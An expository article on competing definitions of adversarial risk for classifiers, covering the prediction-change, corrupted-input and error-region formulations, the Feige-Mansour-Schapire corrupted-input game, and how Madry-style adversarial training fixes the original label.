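# Corrupted-input definitions of adversarial examples and why they do not guarantee misclassification

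## What is a perturbed input's classification compared with?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. For example, it might take a small grey image of a handwritten digit and output a label from 0 to 9. A learning algorithm fits the classifier's rule to thousands of labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013. In one of their cases, reproduced in Gourdeau's *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a neural network labelled a photograph of a school bus correctly, then labelled it an ostrich after a change too small for the eye to notice.

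The altered photograph still shows a bus, so "ostrich" is wrong. Other alterations change what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, after which people read it as a 5. Some classifiers that had been hardened against small alterations still output 3. Under the most widely used definition of robustness, these classifiers have made no error, because that definition uses the original image's label. A classifier that output 5, in agreement with human readers, would be counted as wrong.

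### Labels, errors and distances

A classifier $h$ gives an output $h(x)$ for each input $x$. That output is judged against the ground truth $c$, a function that gives the correct label $c(x)$ of every input that has one. Nobody can write down $c$ for handwritten digits, so researchers approximate it by asking people. Tramèr and colleagues accepted that an altered digit had a new label only if more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on it, and they allowed for a "garbage class" of images that show no digit. Unaltered images can also be ambiguous, such as one from MNIST, printed by Gourdeau, that could be a 1 or a 7.

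The ordinary measure of a classifier is its test error, the share of fresh inputs that it labels wrongly. Test error estimates the standard risk,

$$\mathrm{Risk}(h,c)=\Pr_{x\leftarrow D}\,[\,h(x)\neq c(x)\,],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that produces the data and $x\leftarrow D$ is a random draw from it. The inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree make up the error region.

Now add an adversary, who takes the original input $x$ and hands the classifier a perturbed input $x'$ in its place. This happens at test time, after training has finished; tampering with the training data is a separate attack, data poisoning. The adversary cannot pick just any $x'$, since swapping one person's 3 for another person's 5 would be no feat. The choice has to come from a perturbation set around $x$, usually a ball, which contains every input within some distance $r$:

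$$\mathrm{Ball}_r(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\leq r\}.$$

The original $x$ lies in its own ball, so the adversary may also leave it alone.

The distance $d$ is usually the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or Hamming distance. For example, an MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The Hamming distance is the number of pixels that differ, and papers on images often write it as ℓ0.

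These distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Turning 20 pixels from black to white gives a Hamming distance of 20, an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and an ℓ2 distance of about 4.5. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 gives a Hamming distance of 784, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 and an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 allows only the second change, while a Hamming limit of 25 allows only the first.

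### Three things the output might differ from

Restricting $x'$ to a ball around $x$ does not determine when an attack has succeeded. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found no consensus on what robustness to such attacks means. They split the adversary's task into three conditions: $x'$ must be an admissible input, be close enough to $x$, and produce the behaviour the adversary wants. The papers they surveyed define the last condition differently. Some require an output that differs from the classifier's output on $x$, while others compare the output with the label that came with $x$.

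Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort these definitions by whether they compare $h(x')$ with $h(x)$, $c(x)$ or $c(x')$ in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

Setting it against $h(x)$, the classifier's own output on the original, gives the prediction-change risk:

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_r(h)=\Pr_{x\leftarrow D}\,[\,\exists x'\in \mathrm{Ball}_r(x):\ h(x')\neq h(x)\,].$$

Prediction-change risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the classifier's output. The formula does not use the ground truth, so a researcher can study this risk without correct labels.

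Setting it against $c(x)$, the correct label of the original, gives the corrupted-input risk:

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(h,c)=\Pr_{x\leftarrow D}\,[\,\exists x'\in \mathrm{Ball}_r(x):\ h(x')\neq c(x)\,].$$

Under this definition, $x'$ is a corrupted copy of $x$, and the classifier is supposed to output the original input's label, $c(x)$. Any labelled test set provides $c(x)$ for its inputs.

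Setting it against $c(x')$, the correct label of the input the classifier actually receives, gives the error-region risk:

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_r(h,c)=\Pr_{x\leftarrow D}\,[\,\exists x'\in \mathrm{Ball}_r(x):\ h(x')\neq c(x')\,].$$

Under this definition, an attack succeeds only if it pushes the input into the error region. Diochnos and colleagues use it as their default because it guarantees that a successful attack causes a misclassification. However, applying it in practice requires knowing $c$ on perturbed inputs, which ordinary data sets do not contain.

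All three formulas depend only on whether a successful $x'$ exists, not on how hard it would be to find. At $r=0$ the ball contains only $x$, so the corrupted-input and error-region risks both equal the standard risk, and the prediction-change risk is zero.

The altered digit shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the classifier labelled the original correctly, so $h(x)=c(x)=3$, and people read the perturbed image as a 5, so $c(x')=5$.

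| Definition | Compared with | Classifier outputs 3 on $x'$ | Classifier outputs 5 on $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $h(x)=3$ | attack fails | attack succeeds |
| Corrupted input | $c(x)=3$ | attack fails | attack succeeds |
| Error region | $c(x')=5$ | attack succeeds | attack fails |

A classifier that outputs 5 labels the perturbed image correctly, but the first two definitions count this as an error, which is a false alarm. If it outputs 3, it mislabels the perturbed image, and the first two definitions miss the error. An output that fits neither image, such as 8, is an error under all three definitions.

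For some uses, 3 is the better answer. If someone wrote a 3 on a form and a vandal added strokes that made it look like a 5, the clerk reading the form needs to recover the 3. The answer is 5 if the classifier is supposed to report what the image now shows. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a difference between two ideas of robustness: how sensitive the output is to corruption of the input, and how faithful the classifier is to the ground truth.

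Papers often compare a perturbed input's classification with the original input's label, but describe a mismatch as an incorrect prediction. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes adversarial examples as inputs perturbed to cause an incorrect prediction. Its formula is $f(x')\neq y$, where $f$ is the classifier, $x'$ is the perturbed input, and $y$ is the label of the original input $x$. The description and the formula match only if the perturbation does not change the correct label.

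### When the definitions coincide

If labels are preserved, meaning $c(x')=c(x)$ for every allowed $x'$, corrupted-input risk equals error-region risk, because $c(x')$ can replace $c(x)$ in the formulas. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity". If the classifier is also right on every original input, prediction-change risk equals both. The school bus example meets both conditions. The example of the 3 that became a 5 fails the first, however accurate the classifier is on the original inputs.

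The second condition can fail as well. Suppose the classifier labels an unperturbed 3 as an 8, and a faint smudge that leaves the digit a 3 changes the output to 3. Under prediction change this is a successful attack, even though the classifier is now correct. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether the original should then count as the adversarial point relative to its correctly classified neighbour. The other two definitions also count this input, because $x$ belongs to its own ball and $h(x)$ is wrong.

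Conversely, a classifier that labels a 3 as an 8 throughout the ball is perfectly robust at that input under prediction change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with certificates, which are computed guarantees that no perturbation below a stated size can change the output. A certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a certified model that is confidently wrong at $x$ stays wrong nearby.

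Corrupted-input risk combines stability with ordinary accuracy, and a short argument shows how. An input $x$ escapes being counted only if $h(x')=c(x)$ for every $x'$ in the ball. Since $x$ is in the ball, $h(x)=c(x)$. Every other output in the ball must then equal $h(x)$ too. Hence

$$1-\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(h,c)=\Pr_{x\leftarrow D}\,[\,h(x)=c(x)\ \text{and}\ h(x')=h(x)\ \text{for all}\ x'\in \mathrm{Ball}_r(x)\,].$$

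The right-hand side is robust accuracy as Brau and colleagues define it, and they report that the whole literature uses this measure. In practice, researchers estimate it by running particular attacks on a test set. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that this estimate is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed where those failed.

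The same argument ties two of the risks together:

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_r(h)\ \leq\ \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(h,c)\ \leq\ \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_r(h)+\mathrm{Risk}(h,c).$$

Prediction-change risk and corrupted-input risk differ by at most the standard risk, so they are nearly equal for an accurate classifier. No such bound holds between error-region risk and either of them. Gourdeau and colleagues note that error-region risk and corrupted-input risk are in general incomparable, because each can be zero while the other is positive.

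Some researchers object to mixing stability with accuracy at all. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues argue that a training penalty based on the true label punishes a network that is stable but wrong, when the penalty was meant to promote only stability. They prefer to compare the network's output on the perturbed input with its output on the original. They also recognize the problem of the altered 3, since a data set may contain "uncertain" images for which a small perturbation ought to change the class.

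### Robustness as a distance

Risk fixes a radius $r$ and asks how often the adversary can succeed within it. Robustness, in the sense of Diochnos and colleagues, asks how far the adversary has to go. For each original input, take the distance to the nearest successful $x'$, then average over the data:

$$\mathrm{Rob}^{\mathrm{ER}}(h,c)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x\leftarrow D}\big[\inf\{r:\ \exists x'\in \mathrm{Ball}_r(x),\ h(x')\neq c(x')\}\big].$$

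Here, inf means the smallest radius that satisfies the condition, or the limit if there is no exact smallest one. Replacing $c(x')$ with $c(x)$ gives the corrupted-input version, and replacing it with $h(x)$ gives the prediction-change version. A good classifier has high robustness and low risk. An input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a distance of zero in the error-region and corrupted-input averages.

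A perfect classifier, with $h=c$ everywhere, has infinite error-region robustness, because no misclassified $x'$ exists at any distance. It correctly outputs 5 on the altered digit. The corrupted-input definition still counts this output as a success for the adversary at a distance of 20 changed pixels, so this image contributes at most 20 to the average robustness. The prediction-change definition gives the same bound.

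### The names in use

Pydi and Jog (2022) observe in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition. Gourdeau and colleagues found authors using the same term for different notions. They name each notion after what the classifier must do inside the ball to avoid an error. Under the corrupted-input condition, it must be "constant in the ball", giving every point the original input's correct label. Under the error-region condition, it must be "exact in the ball", equal to $c$ at every point.

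Casadio and colleagues, writing for people who verify networks formally, use the terms "classification robustness" and "standard robustness". Standard robustness is a form of prediction change that lets the network's output scores move by up to a set amount. Despite its name, it is not the measure that most papers on robustness report. In statistical work, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses "adversarial classification risk" for the corrupted-input quantity. The 2018 taxonomy is still in use, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) adopts all three of its categories.

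| $h(x')$ compared with | Name | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| $h(x)$ | prediction-change risk | standard robustness, in a graded form (Casadio and colleagues); ε-robustness at a point (Brau and colleagues) |
| $c(x)$ | corrupted-input risk | corrupted-instance risk (Diochnos and colleagues); constant-in-the-ball risk (Gourdeau and colleagues); robust error (Tramèr and colleagues); classification robustness (Casadio and colleagues) |
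| $c(x')$ | error-region risk | exact-in-the-ball risk (Gourdeau and colleagues) |

Tramèr and colleagues name two kinds of perturbed input, both starting from a correctly classified original. If the output changes, $x'$ is a "sensitivity" adversarial example. If the correct label changes to another class but the output does not change, $x'$ is an "invariance" adversarial example. They illustrate the second kind, which is a missed error, with the 3 turned into a 5. The first kind includes false alarms unless the perturbation preserves the label, which they state as an assumption behind the definition. An earlier paper by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), made the unchanged label part of the definition itself. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy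 and Locality* (2025) also do this in their own ways. The phrase "corrupted input" is older than these papers, and Gourdeau traces it to 2015 work by Feige, Mansour and Schapire.

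## What did the first corrupted-input models ask of a classifier?

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, start with the example of a company that awards bonuses. A classifier takes an employee's record, with details such as hours worked and contributions to projects, and determines whether the employee deserves a bonus. Someone with an interest in the outcome can slightly alter the record first. A manager might round up a friend's hours or play down a rival's part in a project. The classifier receives only the altered record, but must give the correct answer for the original.

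The right answer is therefore $c(x)$, the label of the original record, whether or not the altered record would merit a bonus if it were genuine.

Researchers had studied corruption at test time before 2015. Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, give the example of a fingerprint scanner whose panel has been smudged by a user with greasy fingers. For each input, their adversary chooses which features to remove or damage, up to a limit on the features' total importance. Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied linear classifiers that can withstand missing attributes. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, describe the model of Feige and colleagues as an extension of that work to arbitrary corruptions and arbitrary classes of classifier.

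### Choosing the corruption before or after seeing the input

Yishay Mansour, Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz published a closely related model in the same year, in *Robust Probabilistic Inference*. They describe it as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The adversary selects a rule that modifies the observations. The predictor uses the modified observations to infer the state of nature, such as whether a message is spam or whether a component has failed. Given a method for making such inferences from unmodified observations, they construct a near-optimal policy for the predictor whose running time is polynomial in the number of observations and the number of possible rules.

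The two 2015 models differ in when the adversary chooses its modification rule. In *Robust inference and local algorithms*, Mansour compares an adversary that chooses the rule in advance with one that chooses it after observing the uncorrupted input. Feige and colleagues study the second kind.

An adversary can do much more damage if it sees the input before choosing how to corrupt it. Suppose two employees are equally likely to come up. One worked 38 hours and does not deserve a bonus, while the other worked 42 hours and does. The adversary can round hours up or down to a multiple of four. If it has to commit to one rule for everybody, rounding up gives 40 and 44, and rounding down gives 36 and 40. The classifier can identify the employee from 36 or 44 and guess at random when it receives 40. Its overall error rate is then 1/4 under either rule, and no other strategy guarantees a lower one.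 An adversary that sees the employee first can round 38 up and 42 down, so the classifier always receives 40 and has an error rate of 1/2 whatever it does.

The adversary that moves later can be written as one that picks a rule in advance, but the list of possible rules is then enormous. Each rule specifies one of $m$ corruptions for every possible input, so there are $m^{|\mathcal X|}$ rules, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of inputs. With two corruptions per input and only 20 inputs, there are more than a million rules. An algorithm whose running time grows with the number of rules is of little use here, so Feige and colleagues needed different methods.

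### The game step by step

In the game, original inputs come from a finite domain $\mathcal X$ and corrupted inputs from a finite domain $\mathcal Z$, which may or may not be the same set. The ground truth, which Feige and colleagues call the target function and write as $f$, is a map $c:\mathcal X\to\{0,1\}$. Another map, $\rho$, gives each original $x$ a perturbation set $\rho(x)\subseteq\mathcal Z$ with at most $m$ members, and each corrupted input can come from at most $m$ originals. The learner is given $\rho$. The members of $\rho(x)$ need not be close to $x$ in any distance.

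One round goes as follows:

1. A random draw from the distribution $D$ produces an original input $x$.
2. The adversary sees $x$ and picks a corrupted input $z\in\rho(x)$.
3. The learner sees $z$, but not $x$, and outputs a number $h(z)$ between 0 and 1.
4. The learner incurs the loss $\ell(h(z),c(x))=|h(z)-c(x)|$.

An output of 0.7 amounts to answering 1 with probability 0.7, and the loss is then the probability of a wrong answer. Averaged over the data, with the adversary always making the most damaging choice, the learner's loss is

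$$L(h)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in\rho(x)}\ell(h(z),c(x))\Big].$$

If $h$ outputs only 0 or 1, this is the corrupted-input risk with $\rho(x)$ in place of the ball. The value of the game is the smallest loss the learner can guarantee. When the learner has to choose from a fixed class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers, or a random mixture of them, the value is

$$\mathrm{error}^*=\min_{h\in\Delta(\mathcal H)}L(h),$$

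where $\Delta(\mathcal H)$ is the set of mixtures. A strategy is $\varepsilon$-optimal for the learner if it guarantees a loss of at most $\mathrm{error}^*+\varepsilon$.

Feige and colleagues contrast their model with the older "malicious noise" model, in which an adversary corrupts a small fraction of the examples arbitrarily. In their model, the adversary can corrupt every example, but only in the ways that $\rho$ allows.

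### A corrupted input need not have a label

The ground truth $c$ assigns labels only to members of $\mathcal X$. A corrupted record $z$ might be one that no employee could honestly have, in which case $c(z)$ does not exist. The error-region risk, which compares $h(z)$ with $c(z)$, is then undefined. We can always determine whether the learner recovered the label of the original record $x$, even when we cannot say whether $z$ is misclassified.

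Extending $c$ to the corrupted inputs would not help. In the rounding example, a record of 40 hours could come from the employee who worked 38 hours or the one who worked 42. The learner should answer 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and no function of $z$ alone can give both answers.

When $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal Z$ are the same set, $c(z)$ exists, but the loss does not depend on it, so false alarms can occur. Suppose an honest 40-hour week earns a bonus and a 38-hour week does not, and a manager changes a friend's record from 38 to 40. If the classifier awards the bonus, the game counts an error even though $h(z)=c(z)=1$. Counting an error is reasonable for this purpose, because the company has paid a bonus that the friend had not earned.

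The set $\rho(x)$ need not contain $x$, unlike the usual ball around $x$, and the learner's classifier only has to be defined on $\mathcal Z$. So $h(x)$ may be undefined, in which case there is no standard risk to compare with the loss under attack.

### Learning from uncorrupted examples

Feige and colleagues study two versions of the game, which differ in what the learner knows. In the learning version, the learner does not know the distribution $D$. It receives a sample $S$ of uncorrupted inputs with their labels, and knows how the adversary could corrupt each one. It also has access to an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle, an ordinary learning method that does not account for adversaries. Given a weighted list of labelled inputs, the oracle returns the classifier in $\mathcal H$ with the smallest total weight of errors.

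An obvious approach is to list every corruption of every training input, give each the original's label, and apply the ordinary training method to the whole list. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case where this fails badly. In one instance, there are 200 originals, half positive and half negative, with 100 corruptions each. All inputs are points on a line, and a classifier labels everything to the right of a threshold positive. Every point except 0 is easy to classify correctly. One negative original has all 100 of its corruptions at 0, and 99 of the positive originals have one corruption each there.

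Labelling the point 0 negative gives 99 errors on the list, while labelling it positive gives 100, so the ordinary method labels it negative. But those 99 errors belong to 99 different originals, and the adversary needs only one error per original. It can therefore defeat 99 of the 200 originals, a loss of 49.5%. If the classifier labels the point positive, all 100 errors belong to the same original, so the adversary can defeat only that one, a loss of 0.5%.

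The 2015 algorithm avoids this by repeatedly changing the weights:

1. Give every corruption of every training input a weight of 1.
2. Rescale the weights so that the corruptions of each original add up to 1.
3. Call the ordinary method on the weighted list, and keep the classifier it returns.
4. Multiply the weight of every corruption that this classifier got wrong by $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and go back to step 2.

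After $T$ rounds the learner has classifiers $h_1,\dots,h_T$, and it answers each input with one of them picked at random.

In the first round of the threshold example, the method wrongly labels the point 0 negative, because the 99 positive corruptions there weigh 1/100 each, for a total of 0.99, while the negative original's corruptions total 1. With $\eta=0.5$, the update raises the weight of each of the 99 to $1.5/100.5$, for a total of about 1.48. The negative original's corruptions still total 1, so the method labels the point 0 positive from the second round on. Further updates do not reverse this, because all 100 of the negative original's corruptions are wrong together and rescaling cancels the increase in their weights.

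The general argument treats the weights as the adversary's strategy. Let $M_x(z,h)$ be 1 if $h(z)\neq c(x)$ and 0 otherwise. The adversary chooses probabilities $P_x$ over the corruptions of each $x$, and the learner chooses probabilities $Q$ over the classifiers in $\mathcal H$. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference to the value which of them commits first:

$$\min_Q\max_P\ \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x}\big[P_x^{\top}M_xQ\big]=\max_P\min_Q\ \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x}\big[P_x^{\top}M_xQ\big].$$

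Against a fixed $P$, the learner's best reply is a single classifier, which the ordinary method finds. Meanwhile, the weights shift towards the corruptions that have caused the most loss so far. Feige and colleagues prove that after $T\geq 4|S|\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the average strategies of both players are $\varepsilon$-optimal on the sample. In Ahmadi and colleagues' restatement, the learner's average loss is within $2\sqrt{\ln m/T}$ of the best possible, so the number of rounds needed does not depend on the sample size. For ten corruptions per input and $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 920 rounds are enough.

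The guarantee applies to the random mixture. The adversary has to choose $z$ before the learner draws one of its classifiers, so there may be no single classifier that does equally well. Ahmadi and colleagues needed a single classifier to defend image classifiers against adversarial patches, so they used the majority vote of $h_1,\dots,h_T$. The vote can be wrong at $z$ only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong there, in which case the mixture's loss at $z$ is at least 1/2. Voting therefore at most doubles the loss.

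### How many examples the learner needs

A strategy that works on the sample might fail on new inputs. Feige and colleagues prove that the loss on the sample and the loss on the whole distribution differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the sample size is at least

$$|S|\geq\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

The bound holds for all simple averages of classifiers in $\mathcal H$ at once. One factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ is standard for estimating an average to within $\varepsilon$. The other arises because the learner uses mixtures. The proof approximates each mixture by an average of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ classifiers, and the bound must cover every such average. With a million classifiers, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 184,000 examples, ignoring constants, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that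 number by 16.

Attias and colleagues reduced the dependence on accuracy to $1/\varepsilon^2$. They also removed the requirement that $\mathcal H$ be finite, which had excluded, for example, the set of all thresholds on a line. Their bound replaces $|\mathcal H|$ with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible combination, but it now grows with the number of corruptions per input. Attias and colleagues report that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) later obtained a bound that depends on this number only through its logarithm.

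Attias and colleagues also extended the algorithm to more than two labels and to predictions of real numbers. As before, the learner sees only the corrupted input and is scored against the true label of the uncorrupted one. They describe the model as closely related to the min-max objective of Madry and colleagues, which uses an ℓ∞ ball as the perturbation set. Their own bounds don't require a distance between inputs, but they do require a finite list of corruptions, and a ball contains infinitely many inputs.

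### The lowest possible loss

In the other version of the game, which Feige and colleagues call the inference setting, the learner knows $D$ and can look up $c(x)$ for any original $x$. It can also use any function from $\mathcal Z$ to $[0,1]$ as its classifier. It doesn't know which original was corrupted to produce the $z$ it receives, but it has everything else, so the remaining loss is due entirely to the corruptions.

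This loss can be calculated from what Feige and colleagues call the interference graph. The graph has one point for each original input, with negative inputs (label 0) on one side and positive inputs (label 1) on the other. An edge joins a negative input $x_0$ to a positive input $x_1$ if some corrupted input $z$ can come from both, that is, if $\rho(x_0)\cap\rho(x_1)\neq\emptyset$.

For each line in the graph, the adversary can turn both inputs into the same $z$, and no answer to $z$ matches both labels. If the learner outputs $h(z)=p$, it loses $p$ on the negative input and $1-p$ on the positive one, for a total of 1 whatever $p$ is. Now suppose the adversary picks a matching, which is a set of lines that share no endpoints. If all inputs are equally likely, it can force one error per line in the matching. Otherwise, it can divide an input's probability among several lines, which gives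 a fractional matching.

The learner can respond by accepting possible errors on some inputs. These inputs form a vertex cover, a set $C$ that includes at least one end of every line. When $z$ arrives, the learner lists the originals that could have produced it and crosses out those in $C$. The remaining originals all have the same label, because a line would join any two with different labels, and at least one of them would be in $C$. The learner outputs the shared label, or any label if no originals remain. It can be wrong only when the original is in $C$, so its loss is at most the total probability of $C$.

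In a two-sided graph, the smallest total weight of a vertex cover equals the largest total weight of a fractional matching. The adversary's guarantee and the learner's guarantee therefore meet, and the optimal loss is

$$L^*=\min_{C\ \text{a vertex cover}}\ \sum_{x\in C}D(x).$$

Suppose there are four employees, each equally likely to come up. Ana and Dan deserve a bonus, while Ben and Carla do not. The manager, who is the adversary, can turn Ana's or Ben's record into $z_1$, and Ana's or Carla's into $z_2$. Dan's record cannot be confused with anyone else's. The graph has two lines, Ana–Ben and Ana–Carla, and Ana alone covers both. The learner refuses the bonus at $z_1$ and $z_2$, so it is always right about Ben, Carla and Dan, and its loss is 1/4. No learner can do better, because the adversary can turn both Ana's and Ben's records into $z_1$, where any decision is wrong for one of them.

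The optimal loss depends on the probabilities as well as the lines. If Ana comes up 60% of the time, Ben and Carla 10% each and Dan 20%, the learner does best by accepting errors on Ben and Carla. It then awards the bonus at both altered records, and the optimal loss is 0.2.

The learner's policy in these cases is deterministic, and Feige and colleagues prove that with two labels a deterministic optimal policy always exists. Randomness did help against the adversary that has to pick one rounding rule in advance, where tossing a coin at 40 hours halved the learner's guaranteed loss.

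Computing the whole graph is often impractical, since records with 30 yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion possible inputs. But the learner only has to answer for the $z$ it received. It checks at most $m$ originals that could have become $z$, and if it finds one outside the vertex cover, it outputs that original's label. Feige and colleagues gave a randomized procedure that decides whether an input belongs to a nearly minimal cover by examining only a small neighbourhood of the graph. Its running time grows with a power of $\log|\mathcal X|$ instead of with $|\mathcal X|$. For inputs with unequal probabilities, they concede that the known bounds on the constant factors might be prohibitively large.

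### More than two labels

Feige, Mansour and Schapire extended the inference game to any number of labels in *Robust Inference for Multiclass Classification* (2018). The learner's goal is still to predict the true label of the original input. They found "stark differences" from the two-label case. Lines between pairs of inputs are no longer enough to describe the game, so they used a hypergraph, in which one edge can join three or more inputs.

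*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a graph of the pairs that share a corruption does not determine the best possible loss. Three equally likely originals with different labels give the same graph whenever each pair shares a corruption. If one corrupted input can come from all three, the best possible loss is 2/3. If only pairs can be confused, the learner can choose at random between the two possible labels, which lowers the loss to 1/2.

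Randomness now helps the learner. When only pairs can be confused, a fixed classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, can protect just one of the three originals, for a loss of 2/3. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) works out a case with five equally likely originals in a ring, all with different labels, where each can be confused only with its two neighbours. The best fixed classifier has a loss of 3/5, and the best randomized one has a loss of 1/2. The paper also shows that, for other data, randomizing can reduce the loss by an amount arbitrarily close to 1/2. Rings of three or five cannot occur with two labels, because the labels would have to alternate around the ring, which requires an even number of originals.

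Dai and colleagues write the general problem as a linear program. Let $q_x$ be the probability that the learner recovers the label of $x$ whatever the adversary does. The optimal loss is

$$1-\max_q\sum_x D(x)\,q_x\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_x\geq0,\quad \sum_{x\in e}q_x\leq1\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $e$ ranges over the sets of differently labelled originals that can all become the same corrupted input. With two labels, the edges join only pairs, as in the interference graph. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) uses a two-sided graph of this kind to bound a different loss, one that also depends on how confident the classifier is.

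Dai and colleagues applied their method to standard image data sets, using the training images as the originals. The full program was often too large to solve, so they also computed bounds that ignore the larger edges. They found that classifiers trained on perturbed images fell much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two. A person could look at the corrupted images and label them, but the calculation does not use those labels.

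## How did this comparison become the standard measure of robustness?

The comparison with the original label spread among neural-network researchers mainly as part of a training method. By 2017 they had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, but these were often designed for one known attack, and a stronger attack could defeat them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first specified what a robust classifier should guarantee, then trained networks to meet that specification.

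Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ of a network that minimize its average loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that grows as the network does worse on an input $x$ with label $y$. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary change the input before the network receives it:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

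An input $x$ and its label $y$ are drawn at random. The adversary changes $x$ to $x+\delta$, choosing the perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$ to maximize the loss, but leaves $y$ unchanged. The designer chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of this maximum loss.

If $L$ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the inner maximum is 1 exactly when some allowed $x'$ has $h(x')\neq y$, so $\rho$ is the corrupted-input risk. Training needs a smoother loss, and Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to $y$. A small value still limits the risk. Whenever another label beats $y$, $p_y$ is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, which gives

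$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}\leq\rho(\theta)/\ln 2.$$

An adversarial loss of 0.07, for example, means a corrupted-input risk of at most about 10%.

### An attack and a training method that hold the label fixed

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input in small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

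The gradient $\nabla_xL$ gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only "up" or "down", so every pixel moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to that range. On MNIST, each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and the attack took 40 steps of 0.01, enough to reach the edge of the range from the centre. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step.

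Adversarial training repeats this search throughout training:

1. Draw labelled inputs $(x,y)$ from the training set.
2. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around each $x$.
3. Run PGD to raise the loss for the label $y$.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed input, again for the label $y$.

Every step uses the label that came with $x$. Suppose $x$ is a 3, and PGD produces an image that people read as a 5. The network gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.05. The loss is $-\ln 0.05\approx3.0$, so PGD has found a strong attack, and step 4 changes the network to make it more likely to output 3 for a picture of a 5.

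Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies step 4 when the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

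Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack. An MNIST network trained in the ordinary way fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under the one-step attack, while the adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained network was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

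### Where the assumption enters

Whether the allowed changes preserve labels depends on the choice of $S$. Mądry and colleagues say they choose $S$ "so that it captures perceptual similarity between images". That choice preserves labels if $S$ contains only changes that leave an image looking the same to people. But the formula accepts any $S$, and their experiments used an ℓ∞ ball of fixed radius. They called better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

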